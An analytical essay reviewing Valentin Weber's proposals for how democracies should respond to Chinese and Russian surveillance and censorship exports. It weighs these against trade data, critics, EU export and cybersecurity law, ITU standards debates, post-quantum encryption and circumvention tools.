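# Valentin Weber's policy proposals for democracies against exported AI surveillance

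## What Weber says is being exported, and whether it spreads

Valentin Weber is a senior research fellow at a Berlin think tank, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). He studies how Chinese and Russian surveillance and censorship technology reaches other countries and what democracies should do about it. According to DGAP's *Dr. Valentin Weber*, he leads the project "China's AI Exports", funded by the German Foreign Office. The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded organization that supports anti-censorship tools, supported his 2019 research. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation in Washington, published his fullest set of proposals in February 2025.

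Companies in China, and on a smaller scale in Russia, sell governments equipment for watching people and filtering what they read. The sellers often provide training, and the Chinese state sometimes provides credit. Weber's advice to democracies relies on the claims that this trade has reached most of the world and that the equipment does abroad at least part of what it does in China. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is harder to establish, and two well-known sceptical arguments apply to it.

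### What the buyers get

Surveillance cameras are the most visible product. According to Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, together held about 34 percent of the world market in 2024. Filtering equipment is less visible because it sits inside internet providers' networks, where it inspects traffic and can block particular words or sites.

A city brain is an AI system that merges a city's data streams (traffic cameras, energy meters, municipal records) in a command centre and suggests or takes action. Operators see a "digital twin", a working model of the city that shows vehicles, pedestrians and police units on a map. In Hangzhou the system clears traffic for police cars, which helps police reach road accidents quickly but also gives protesters less time to gather. Hundreds of Chinese cities run a city brain, but there is less evidence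 of them abroad. Kuala Lumpur bought one from Alibaba in 2018 to manage traffic, and in November 2024 Lenovo announced an AI system that lets operators in Barcelona and other cities search video footage. Lenovo does not call this a city brain. Weber treats it as much the same thing, although its search software comes from Nvidia, an American company.

Many of these sales include training. Meiya Pico, a Chinese company whose tools extract data from phones and computers, had trained more than 1,000 foreign police and other law enforcement staff by 2019. Weber says buyers have been offered free trials, subsidised prices and Chinese state loans, and that Ecuador got surveillance equipment in exchange for oil.

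### Counting the countries

In *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, Weber (2019) tried to measure how far these controls had spread. He counts surveillance, censorship, induced self-censorship and state propaganda as information controls. Surveillance comes first in his scheme because a government needs to see what people say to know what to block or whom to frighten.

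Weber worked from company reports, news articles, laws and technical measurements of networks, and looked for three indicators in each country. Technology meant surveillance or filtering equipment that the police or other authorities probably operate themselves. Training covered courses for officials, police and companies, and also trips for journalists. Imitation meant copying a law or a technique, as Uzbekistan did with Russia's law on state surveillance. One indicator places a country at the edge of a "technosphere", his term for the countries to which one power's control technology, techniques and laws have spread. The full set places it at the core. (The full set is three for China and two for Russia, since he found no substantial evidence of Russian training abroad.)

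Weber found at least one indicator of Chinese or Russian controls in 110 countries. Chinese controls had reached 102 of them and Russian controls 28, with 20 countries on both lists. He counted ten countries in China's core group: Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Russia, Tanzania, Thailand, Uganda, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Tanzania went through the stages almost in order. Huawei announced a "safe city" there in 2014, Dahua put face-recognising cameras in the Zanzibar president's office in 2015, Tanzanian journalists attended a fellowship in China in 2016, and a deputy minister then praised China for replacing foreign websites with homegrown ones.

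Weber's list of 102 countries includes 73 where he found Chinese technology and 75 where he found Chinese training, so 29 are listed without any equipment that he could identify. Australia, for example, is listed because its journalists went on study tours. The better figure for how many countries use Chinese equipment for surveillance or filtering is 73, though it counts a single camera contract the same as a nationwide system.

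Regime type mattered less for buying than for imitation. The 110 buyers included 41 democracies, 24 hybrid regimes (which mix democratic and authoritarian features) and 37 authoritarian states; eight had no rating. Of the 19 imitators, 58 percent were authoritarian, 37 percent hybrid and 5 percent democratic. The one democracy was Malaysia, where the imitation Weber describes is a former deputy prime minister's remark that China's surveillance methods were worth copying. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that equipment sells almost anywhere, while the laws and habits that go with it spread mainly among governments that already lean that way.

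Weber's other explanation is "interconnectedness", the density of a country's ties to China. He measures it by membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. He reports that 84 of the 102 recipients of Chinese controls, or 82 percent, were members. This is not decisive evidence, because 138 countries had joined, roughly seven in ten of all those China could have supplied.

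Comparing rates is a fairer test. Chinese controls had reached 84 of the initiative's 138 members, or 61 percent. They had also reached 18 of the 54 countries outside it (the 193 United Nations members minus China and the 138), or about a third. Members of the initiative were nearly twice as likely to be on the list.

This association does not show that joining the initiative caused the imports. Trade, loans and friendly relations could lead a government both to join and to buy the cameras. Some of the dealings also predate the initiative, which began in 2013. Zimbabwe was reportedly discussing Chinese interception equipment in 2005, and Venezuelan officials went to Shenzhen in 2008 to study an identity card. China also runs some of its journalist training as part of the initiative, so membership itself makes a country more likely to be on the list.

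### The 2025 diagnosis

By 2025 Weber had widened the subject from censorship and cameras to data. "Data-centric authoritarianism" is his name for rule that collects and analyses very large amounts of digital data in order to control people. Weber picks out four technologies that could strengthen it:

- **AI surveillance**, including face recognition, city brains and language models that detect political discontent in online posts.
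- **Neurotechnology and immersive devices**, such as headsets that track brain activity or eye movements and so give clues to a person's mental state. Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces is world-class, but China's most successful headset maker, PICO, had 7 percent of the world market in 2024 against 64 percent for Meta.
- **Quantum technologies**, above all computers that could break the encryption now protecting most online communication. The estimate Weber uses is the early 2030s.
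- **State digital currencies**, which let a central bank see individual payments and block them. China's accounted for nearly half the transactions on one cross-border platform for banks, but Google's app store showed only a little over ten thousand downloads of the consumer app.

Only AI surveillance has a broad export record. With the other three Weber is mostly forecasting.

Weber writes that Chinese AI surveillance products have spread to over eighty countries, citing the 2023 version of a trade study by four economists. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in the later version, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021. They started from a bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then searched company websites and the news. They found Chinese deals with 83 of the hundred largest economies and American deals with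 57. Nearly half of the Chinese deals were with mature democracies. A single deal puts a country in the count, even if the buyer is a private firm.

Weber argues that buyers are locked in to Chinese suppliers because systems from different makers do not work together and changing supplier is expensive. He also expects many Chinese-built smart cities to be upgraded into city brains. The compatibility problem is plausible, since Chinese cities have it too. Weber (2025) notes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that police there often use software that does not work with other city services. His evidence that foreign buyers stay is slight, consisting only of Kuala Lumpur, which has deepened its cooperation with China since 2018. Britain announced in 2023 that it would remove Chinese-linked cameras from sensitive government sites, but poorer states may not be able to afford to switch.

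Weber sees four reasons, apart from profit, for Beijing to export surveillance technology. The tools help friendly autocrats stay in power, and such rulers tend to be more open to close security ties with China. Chinese vendors abroad gather data, which Chinese law obliges them to share with the intelligence services. Better-equipped foreign police can find Chinese dissidents, and some governments, including Thailand's, hand them back. Each country that adopts Chinese methods also makes them look more normal; Weber points to Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia, which have all pursued a single state-controlled gateway for international internet traffic. Weber infers these reasons from China's interests. He cites the trade study for the first, but Beraja and colleagues studied who buys and when, and had no data to test whether Beijing subsidises the sales as foreign policy.

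### Is the Chinese model too expensive to copy?

Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued in a 2019 Brookings Institution paper that Russia's model is easier for other regimes to adopt than China's. In Weber's summary, they held that the equipment behind China's camera network and the Great Firewall (its system for blocking foreign websites) costs too much for most regimes to import at scale. The Russian approach of the time was cheap by comparison because it relied on passing repressive laws, intimidating internet companies and keeping control of online spaces. Weber's 2019 data give this some support. Eight of the 28 countries that Russian controls had reached imitated Russia, compared with eleven of 102 for China.

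Weber has argued the opposite since he was a doctoral candidate, when he predicted in *Why China's Internet Censorship Model Will Prevail Over Russia's* that autocrats would prefer the Chinese system because it filters more and because Chinese firms can supply and service it. He also suggested that the Russian equipment might cost buyers more. In 2025 he added that governments as poor as those of Zimbabwe and Uganda have found money for surveillance because their survival depends on it, and that trials, subsidies, loans and barter help cover the rest. Russia has turned increasingly to filtering hardware and face recognition since 2019. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025), Weber argues that the Chinese company's low-cost AI model makes repression cheaper.

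The trade data partly support this. Poor and undemocratic countries clearly do buy, but the average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample of Beraja and colleagues signed 2.2 Chinese deals in fourteen years. That is too few to refute Polyakova and Meserole's doubt that most regimes could import the system at scale.

Financing also explains less than Weber's examples suggest. Cheap credit may explain Ecuador's case, but countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and the result was similar when the economists looked at separate kinds of official finance. The median Chinese contract was worth 22.5 million dollars, compared with 21.5 million for other exporters, though the economists knew the value of only about one deal in twenty and could not see how much equipment each contract bought.

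The evidence better supports Weber's point about survival. Beraja and colleagues compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no such rise before the unrest or in the two years after it. They also found none in mature democracies or in imports of American surveillance AI, but Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern. The estimates are only borderline statistically significant. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if frightened governments treat surveillance as security spending and find the money when they need it.

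Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The study does not show that the equipment makes countries less free, and the economists, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), call the imports and the decline "the joint outcome of a regime's pursuit of greater political control". Imports from the United States were associated with a similar but noisier decline. One of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers, but six cases are too few to support a conclusion.

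### Does it work without the informers?

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the Chinese state's grip depends more on informants than on technology, an objection that discounts on equipment can't answer. WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), a radio programme with Pei as its guest, cites estimates of up to 16 million political informants. A camera can record who enters an internet café, but people have to check that the café is registering its customers and visit dissidents at home. A foreign government can buy the cameras within a year, but it will still lack the network of people that the Communist Party spent eight decades building.

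Weber replies that China is not unusual in this respect. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 including informers and part-time spies. A decade ago, China had a little less than one uniformed officer per 700 people. The comparison is uneven because only the higher East German figure includes informers. Adding 16 million informants to China's two million police brings its ratio to about one in 78. Weber's point still holds for at least some countries, since Iran's Basij militia alone has about a million people in a population of 89 million, which is close to China's ratio.

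It holds up less well for what Weber calls swing states, countries between democracy and autocracy, which by his own account may have invested much less in their security services. Here he falls back on training, but his best example is mixed evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei engineers had helped Zambian officials get into the phones of opposition politicians after the officials had failed on their own. Know-how evidently can travel with the equipment, but the Zambians needed the engineers.

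Weber grants that such help may not make up for a weak security apparatus. He concludes that importers can fall well short of China and still frighten people out of protesting. This is much easier to defend than the broader claim that a whole system is being exported.

In October 2025 Weber moved closer to Pei's view, agreeing that intimidation works best in person and that China's technical surveillance remains mostly passive. It can cancel someone's train ticket, for example, but not visit them in person. He expects AI to add the physical presence it lacks. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a successor to the city brain, first in Yichang and Wuyishan, that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot. If machines like these could do the informers' work, and China sold them abroad, Pei's objection would be much weaker. For now the robots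 are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and the essay deals only with China.

The same essay also describes failures of surveillance in China. The country has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, yet thousands of people in several cities protested against the COVID lockdowns in November 2022. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began riding rented bicycles 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, for fun. The authorities monitored the rides for weeks but misjudged how popular they would become, and banned them in a panic once bicycles had clogged the highway. Since the rides surprised a state with that many cameras and with Pei's informants, a government with two Chinese contracts should not expect to foresee much.

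Weber's policy advice does not require a perfect copy of the Chinese system abroad. His report of February 2025 sets out seven steps for democratic governments and civil society:

1. Track the spread of China's data-centric authoritarianism and counter it.
2. Draw up a roadmap for governing the highly personal data that neurotechnologies and immersive devices collect.
3. Keep AI systems transparent and protect them from misuse.
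4. Support the development of new technologies that preserve privacy.
5. Slow China's progress toward quantum computers that can break encryption, and put no backdoors into democracies' own quantum-era encryption and networks.
6. Speed up civil society's move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer.
7. Take a more active part in the international bodies that set technical standards, so that authoritarian approaches do not become the norm.

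## Export controls, supplier checks and technical standards

In 2025 Weber said it was very difficult, if not impossible, for democracies to stop non-military surveillance technology from crossing borders. One reason, which Weber had given in 2019, is that much of the equipment is dual-use technology, meaning goods or software with both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a camera that counts cars at a junction can also be used to track a dissident.

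Weber's proposals are modest. He wants better records of the trade in AI surveillance, a delay to one Chinese technology, and more participation by democracies in the bodies that write technical standards. He has since made a tougher proposal for Europe, that regulators should consider which country a supplier comes from.

### A database of exports

Several research centres have mapped Chinese surveillance exports, but each keeps its own data and many have not updated it for some time. The four trackers that Weber lists, one of them his own, date from 2019 and 2020. A journalist who wants to know what a Chinese company has sold and where may have to search dozens of websites and papers. Weber proposes a regularly updated central platform that would also show how a project such as a smart city changes after the sale. He does not say who should run or fund it. He also does not say that it should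 be public, although the journalists and activists he wants to help would need access to it.

The database is probably the easiest of Weber's proposals to defend, because existing counts show so little about what each deal involved. Recording the size of each system, who operates it and whether it still works would help settle whether buyers are locked in to Chinese suppliers. The database would not stop any sales by itself, and it would still depend heavily on company announcements and news reports, while police forces rarely publicize their purchases of interception equipment.

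### What export controls can reach

Democracies can use export controls to deny China things it needs or to prevent their own companies from equipping autocrats, but not to block China's sales directly. A German or American licence requirement can't keep Hikvision from shipping cameras out of Hangzhou, for example.

The only export control Weber's seven steps call for is blocking exports of quantum computers that could break encryption. They include no new controls on cameras, face recognition or AI chips. He cites as a model members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and apply them through national law. The group includes Russia but not China. Several members had begun to control certain quantum computers by mid-2024. In 2025, the EU added quantum computers and some of the cooling equipment and electronics they need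 to its common control list, so much of what Weber asked for now exists.

The controls may not delay China by much. According to Weber, China's planned government spending on quantum technology was four times that of the United States as of 2023. Chinese researchers produced 33.9 percent of publications on post-quantum cryptography, against 12.1 percent for Americans, and 33.6 percent of those on quantum communication, against 16.8 percent. Because these publications are about protecting messages, they don't show that China leads in building the quantum computers that would break the encryption. But a country with that much money and expertise can probably develop some of what it can't buy. Even a short delay would still help, by giving people more time to change their encryption.

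Weber points out that Chinese products let autocrats avoid the limited human rights controls that might bind a Western seller. If Germany refuses a licence, the customer can buy from China instead. A refusal may therefore do little to prevent repression, but that doesn't justify granting the licence, because refusing still keeps a German company from taking part. In 2019 Weber asked democracies to make sure that their surveillance companies neither abuse human rights nor become complicit in abuse, but did not propose a licensing system for this.

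The same paper calls democracies "avid buyers" of this equipment, which Weber gives as one reason there is no easy answer. A government whose own police use Chinese cameras is also badly placed to warn Uganda against them.

### A camera exporter under EU law

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) has applied since September 2021. It requires a licence to export items on a common list, which includes phone interception equipment and some spyware. Article 5 extends the regulation to unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An item qualifies only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance of people, using data from information and telecommunication systems.

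Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell an authoritarian interior ministry 500 street cameras and software that searches recorded video for a particular face. Neither product is on the EU's dual-use control list. The European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 exclude cameras that film public spaces from Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, because they do not take data from information and telecommunication systems. The company can therefore export the cameras without a licence, unless sanctions or another rule prevents it.

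The software is a harder case. According to the guidelines, face recognition that analyses stored video can qualify, but only if the maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. If it does qualify, there are three ways in which the company might come to need a licence:

- The national export authority tells the company that the software is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.
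- The company learns from its own checks that the ministry intends such a use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- The company only suspects such a use. This is enough only if its own country has passed a stricter national rule.

A company that asks few questions is therefore less likely to learn something that triggers the duty to notify. Past sales suggest that this weakness in the regulation matters in practice. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese public surveillance projects, and that the French company Morpho had sold face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. Under the 2024 guidelines, ordinary street cameras like those from Axis would still fall outside Article 5.

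The narrow wording came out of a long dispute. In 2016 the Commission proposed a separate EU list of surveillance technology and a broad human rights clause for unlisted goods. Industry groups such as DigitalEurope objected that vague criteria would leave companies to judge the conduct of foreign governments, and that EU companies would lose sales to competitors in countries without the same controls. Amnesty, Access Now and other human rights groups wanted binding checks on customers, refusals where the risk of abuse was serious, and publication of licensing decisions. The compromise of November 2020 narrowed the clause for unlisted goods and dropped the separate list. Human rights groups did win a requirement that the Commission publish yearly figures on cyber-surveillance licences.

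Enforcement remains national. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The spyware already required a licence, which is much easier to prove than what an exporter of unlisted software knew about its customer.

### How a standard can carry surveillance

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. Most standards are voluntary, but companies follow them because customers want compatible products, and governments sometimes write them into tenders or laws. If a standard for online accounts includes a field for the user's legal name, every product that follows it has to collect the name. Police with access to the records can then identify users without special equipment.

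Weber's example is the metaverse, a loose term for shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset or a screen. He writes that Beijing proposed a Digital Identity System linking what people do there to their real identity, occupation and social media accounts. He thinks this would "standardize surveillance on a global level". The proposal came from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. The system could store such details permanently and share them with the police to keep order in the virtual world, according to Protos' *China wants all metaverse users tagged and monitored like its citizens*, which summarises Politico's reporting.

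China Mobile made the proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU had set up a focus group on the metaverse in December 2022 to do preparatory work on standards, although such groups can't adopt standards themselves. The group finished in June 2024 with 52 approved documents. ITU's *LS/i on the final report of the Focus Group on metaverse* (2024) lists the group's finished and unfinished work, and no title matches a digital identity system for users. The closest is perhaps an unfinished framework for "building a trustworthy digital human", which had editors from a Chinese government institute and Beijing Normal University.

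The proposal did not become a standard, and the group did not approve it as a separate document. Part of the idea survived in *Challenges to achieving trustworthy metaverse* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a report the group approved at its last meeting. The report states that each digital identity should be unique and accountable, and that it "can also be tracked to a specific owner in the real world". It does not propose police access or a record of occupations, and it is not binding. Two of its four authors worked for China Mobile and China Unicom, both state-owned operators, but the lead editor was at a British university and a British government official chaired the working group.

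A revised version, ITU's *Technical challenges to achieving trustworthy metaverses* (2025), no longer contains the sentence about tracking. It describes a digital identity as something like an avatar that a user gets after logging in. It also says that names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers "need to be protected", where the earlier text said they "need to be handled". ITU lists China Mobile and China Unicom among the revision's supporters, alongside three Korean institutions. It isn't clear who asked for the changes, so they don't prove that democratic pressure works, but they do show that the wording was open to change and that somebody had to read it closely.

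In June 2026 China Mobile and a Korean research institute submitted updates to a related draft, ITU's *Framework of a trustworthy metaverse infrastructure* (2026), "for consent", the step that opens the approval of an ITU standard. India is backing a separate draft, ITU's *Framework and requirements for identity visualization in and across metaverse*, with a target date of late 2026. Democracies are evidently interested in identity standards too. Whether such a standard enables surveillance depends on which data it requires and who can see them.

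China can also set rules at home without waiting for the ITU. Its industry ministry opened a consultation on a standard for "digital human identity" in the metaverse on 26 January 2026 and closed it four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on proposed standard* (2026). If Chinese companies build such requirements into products they also sell abroad, the requirements could spread without an international vote.

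"New IP", another Chinese proposal, would redesign the basic rules by which data travel across the internet. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025), from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, describes it as a top-down design that would give governments near-total control over data flows. The ITU had not adopted it by September 2025, but it remained in the agency's study groups.

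Neither case shows that China can simply write surveillance into world standards, but both support Weber's advice to monitor standards bodies, since a failed proposal can return under another title. Monitoring takes a lot of work, however. The metaverse group alone received 1,161 input documents in fifteen months, and Weber does not say who would pay civil society groups to read them.

### Connected cars and the country of origin

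A standard that specifies how a product should work offers little protection against a supplier who later misuses legitimate access. Weber and Maria Pericàs Riera, a fellow at the Internet Society, discussed this problem in November 2025, using cars as an example. A connected car records where it goes and how its owner drives. Its battery management system monitors charge and temperature, and an attacker who controlled it might be able to disrupt the battery. The concern here is espionage and sabotage in Europe more than repression abroad.

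EU law already sets demanding technical requirements. Since July 2024, makers of all new vehicles have had to show how they manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers' parts. Porsche withdrew its petrol 718 models from the EU market because adapting them to comply would have cost too much. But the rules take no account of the maker's country of origin. A company can pass every test even if its home government could order it to hand over data or send out a harmful software update.

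Weber and Pericàs Riera want a binding EU rule modelled on an American one that took effect in March 2025. The American rule bars certain connectivity and automated driving technology with links to China or Russia, with the first bans applying to cars of model year 2027. The European version would restrict Chinese and Russian components in the parts most exposed to spying or sabotage, such as Wi-Fi and advanced driver assistance. They want it worded more precisely than the American rule, so that carmakers don't have to replace harmless parts. They also urge the EU to act quickly, because Chinese suppliers do not yet have the hold on this market that they gained in Europe's 5G networks, and removing components later would cost more.

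Critics of such rules argue that a component's country of origin is a poor measure of its security, because European components can be badly made and Chinese ones can pass independent inspections. Cars contain parts from many countries, so tracing the origin of every chip and piece of code is expensive. German carmakers are also cautious because they have joint ventures with Chinese companies and sell many cars in China, where the government could retaliate. The German carmakers' association accepts the need for security but wants any ban to exclude auxiliary heaters and the simpler driver assistance systems.

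The objection about inspection is only partly convincing. Inspectors can examine the software in a car today, but not the update its maker will send next year, and Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. A supplier's legal position is therefore relevant evidence for parts that accept remote updates or transmit sensitive data, but much weaker grounds for banning parts that do neither. The proposal withstands the objection only if it is limited to parts exposed in these ways.

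In January 2026 the European Commission moved in this direction by proposing a revised Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern. The proposal covers critical sectors in general, and the Commission named connected vehicles among the areas affected. Huawei objected that excluding suppliers by origin, without technical evidence, would breach world trade rules and the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law, and member states have long disagreed about restricting suppliers. They applied the EU's voluntary 5G guidelines unevenly, and Weber and Pericàs Riera count Hungary and Spain among the governments least willing to restrict Chinese suppliers.

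## Protecting civil society and limiting surveillance at home

Rules for suppliers do little to protect activists whose governments already own surveillance equipment. Weber advises these activists to improve their encryption, and in 2019 he suggested a way to make censorship expensive. He also wants democracies to restrain their own police, to show that a state can fight crime without weakening its citizens' privacy.

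### Harvest now, decrypt later

Most encrypted messengers work in two stages. The two phones first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over a line that others can watch. They then scramble the messages with that key. Quantum computers mainly threaten the first stage. Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, gives attacks on the second stage its lowest priority because they would take enormous resources.

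"Harvest now, decrypt later" exploits the weakness in the first stage:

1. A security service copies an activist's encrypted traffic as it crosses a network, including the exchange that set up the key.
2. It stores the copy, which it can't yet read.
3. Years later it gets a quantum computer that can solve the mathematical problem behind the exchange, and recovers the key.
4. It decrypts the old messages and searches them for names, or for material it can use for blackmail or prosecution.

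Better encryption helps only if it is in place before a government copies the data. Weber and Wright (2023) point out in *(Quantum) Encryption* that little can be done about data already copied. Suppose an organiser sends a message in 2026 naming a colleague who will still live under the same government in 2040. If a quantum computer that can break the message's encryption arrives in 2034, the message endangers the colleague for six years, whatever app the two use by then.

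Weber wants civil society to move early to post-quantum cryptography, especially in countries that are not free. He expects a quantum computer that can break current encryption in the early 2030s, while Meta cites experts who expect one in 10 to 15 years. Even the later estimate leaves little time to spare, since earlier changes of security standard took 10 to 15 years, according to CEPS's *We need to urgently strengthen the EU's transition to a quantum-safe world* (2025).

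Weber writes that states are "surely" harvesting dissidents' data, but he names no case. The inference is reasonable for prominent exiles and opposition leaders but weaker for ordinary protesters, because many security services already collect more data than they can process, as Weber notes. An informer or a seized phone is probably the more urgent danger for most activists.

The case for moving early has become stronger since he wrote. The Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026) reported in *Συναγερμός κρυπτογράφησης* that the US National Security Agency called for post-quantum encryption in December 2026 after AI findings. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) called for an urgent push from industry. They advised users simply to keep their software up to date.

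### Why apps keep the old encryption

Post-quantum algorithms are new, and some have failed. SIKE reached a late round of the American standards competition before researchers broke it. Most services therefore add post-quantum encryption to their existing encryption instead of replacing it.

Signal derives one key by the established method and another by the post-quantum method, then mixes them into a third key that encrypts the message, according to a description Schneier quotes in *Signal's Post-Quantum Cryptographic Implementation*. An attacker has to break both methods to read the message. This requires sending more data and maintaining more code, but those drawbacks are small compared with the risk of relying on an algorithm that turns out to be weak.

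In the same week of December 2026, researchers also found that the post-quantum standards gain less strength than expected at impractically large key sizes. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy say this makes no practical difference, but it shows that cryptographers are still learning how these algorithms behave.

Signal added its first post-quantum layer in 2023, at the start of a conversation. With only that layer, someone who steals a key can read messages until the key changes. Apple's *iMessage with PQ3* describes how iMessage keeps renewing its post-quantum keys during a conversation. Signal has since added a similar protection.

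### Which services are still exposed

In February 2025 Weber listed Viber, WeChat, Line, WhatsApp, Proton Mail and Gmail as exposed to these attacks. The list drew on a survey in *How Germany Can Improve Its Standing in Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Weber and Pericàs, 2024), which was based on companies' public statements up to October 2024. Of the sixteen messengers examined, only Signal and iMessage had deployed post-quantum encryption.

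Proton Mail has changed most. In May 2026 it began offering post-quantum protection, including to free accounts, according to IT Security Guru's *Proton Mail rolls out post-quantum encryption for all users* (2026). But users have to switch it on and update all their Proton apps, and Proton does not re-encrypt the mail already in their accounts. Belfiore (2026) explains in *Post-quantique* that Tuta, a German email service that the 2024 survey left out, also combines old and new encryption.

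WhatsApp's position is less clear. In April 2026 Meta reported post-quantum protection on large parts of its internal traffic but did not say that it covered WhatsApp chats, so activists cannot safely assume that it does. Android's standard messaging still lacked post-quantum protection, according to Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short*. In 2024, Weber and Pericàs found no public sign of a transition at Viber, Line or Gmail.

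WeChat doesn't really belong on the list. Weber and Pericàs left Chinese platforms out of their survey because they assumed that Chinese data rules make those platforms insecure from the outset. A new algorithm would not help, because the strongest cryptography fails "when the government holds the keys", as Weber and Wright put it.

The practical advice is therefore to use Signal, or iMessage if everyone has an Apple device. Both use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people in the conversation hold the keys. But the European University Institute in Florence and Freedom House, an American democracy group, found that at least 17 of 72 countries had blocked end-to-end encrypted services over five years (EUI and Freedom House, 2025). Activists in those countries may have to choose between a safer app and one that their members can open.

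### Making censorship expensive

Censors are less willing to block something when blocking it would hurt the economy. Some circumvention tools (software, such as VPNs, for reaching blocked sites and services) have exploited this through "domain fronting". A request appears to go to an ordinary website on a large cloud service such as Amazon's, while the encrypted part names a blocked one. A censor who can't tell the two apart has to block both or neither. Amazon and Google have since disabled the technique, citing security and legal risks.

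In *A Bold Proposal for Fighting Censorship*, a January 2019 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Weber tried to extend the idea from networks to words. Chinese censors regularly ban the code words that people invent to criticise the government. Weber suggested that protesters use brand names and advertising slogans instead, since banning them would hurt Chinese companies. Lenovo's slogan "Let the World Connect" could also serve as a call to organise. Protesters in Brazil had already used a Johnnie Walker whisky slogan about a giant awakening in 2013.

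Weber acknowledged that this would not unblock any websites. People would also have to learn the slogan's new meaning, and political posts might get lost among the advertisements.

Bateyko (2019) raised a more serious problem in *Collateral Freedom*. WeChat filters combinations of words, so a censor can block a slogan in political messages without blocking it in advertisements. Brand names had already been censored this way. "Huawei" and "ZTE" were among the ten most censored keywords on WeChat in 2018, when users mentioned the companies' role in the trade war with the United States. Bateyko also doubted that losing some chatter on social media would hurt Huawei much. He thought everyday phrases worked better, as when taxi drivers in Guangzhou called a strike by agreeing to take the day off "to have tea". A driver can plausibly claim to have meant tea, but people who suddenly start repeating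 Lenovo's slogan look suspicious.

Bateyko's argument is the stronger one. The original idea works because encryption hides what the censor would need to see, but a slogan on WeChat has no such protection. Bateyko still supported the network version, which the monitoring group GreatFire used to copy news sites onto Amazon's cloud.

### Who pays for circumvention tools, and do they work?

Weber says little about paying for circumvention tools. In 2019 he asked democracies to make devices and communication channels more resistant to filtering and surveillance, but he set out no funding programme. Neither his 2023 memo with Wright nor his seven steps of 2025 mentions money for such tools. The omission is surprising because the Open Technology Fund, which supported his 2019 research, also finances this kind of software.

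Much of the public money has come from the United States through that fund. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which passes money from Congress to the fund, cancelled the fund's grant, then withdrew the cancellation after the fund sued. The episode is a good argument for European governments to contribute, since these tools can't keep up with censors for long without engineers to maintain them.

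The evidence that circumvention tools work is encouraging but incomplete. During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran allowed only approved domestic services, and its international traffic fell by roughly 90 percent, according to Lantern, which makes one such tool. Another, BeePass, had more than 500,000 daily users when the shutdown began, and its operators tested different ways to disguise its traffic as the blocking changed. Ceno, a browser whose users relay pages to one another, grew from 600 active peers to about 8,000 in four weeks. Use of Tor, an anonymity network, collapsed during the blackout, but connections through its unlisted entry points soon recovered.

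These figures show strong demand and some ability to survive, but not how many people reached a blocked site. They also show the limit of the collateral-damage idea, since a frightened government may accept losing nearly all its foreign traffic. Governments can also target the tools without resorting to a shutdown. EUI and Freedom House found that at least 21 of 72 countries blocked them over five years, and some governments also made using them a crime or forced app stores to remove them.

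In 2026 Weber proposed a national mesh network for Taiwan, intended for wartime resilience rather than for evading censorship. Devices in a mesh network pass messages directly to one another, so the network can keep working when cables or mobile masts fail.

### Limits on democratic governments

Weber argues that democracies do not have to deploy every surveillance tool they can buy. In 2019 he cited San Francisco, which had restricted face recognition, and Massachusetts, which was considering restrictions. He also called for police to be publicly accountable for how they use surveillance equipment, and for checks to stop intelligence agencies from using systems meant only for local police.

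The EU's AI Act has since banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban took effect in February 2025. Police can argue that a total ban would lead to deaths in those cases. Weber asks for restrictions but doesn't specify which uses he would allow.

In 2025 Weber added that AI systems should be transparent, to avoid building bias into decisions about people's rights and to let people hold developers and users accountable. Transparency alone would not limit surveillance much, because a city could publish every detail of a camera network and still use it to track everyone.

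Weber also calls for controls on merging data. An electricity meter might show that a flat is using more power than usual, and a street camera might show ten people entering the building. Neither record reveals much by itself, but together they suggest a meeting. A democracy that runs its own city brain would need rules on which records it may combine and for what purpose, but Weber does not draft any.

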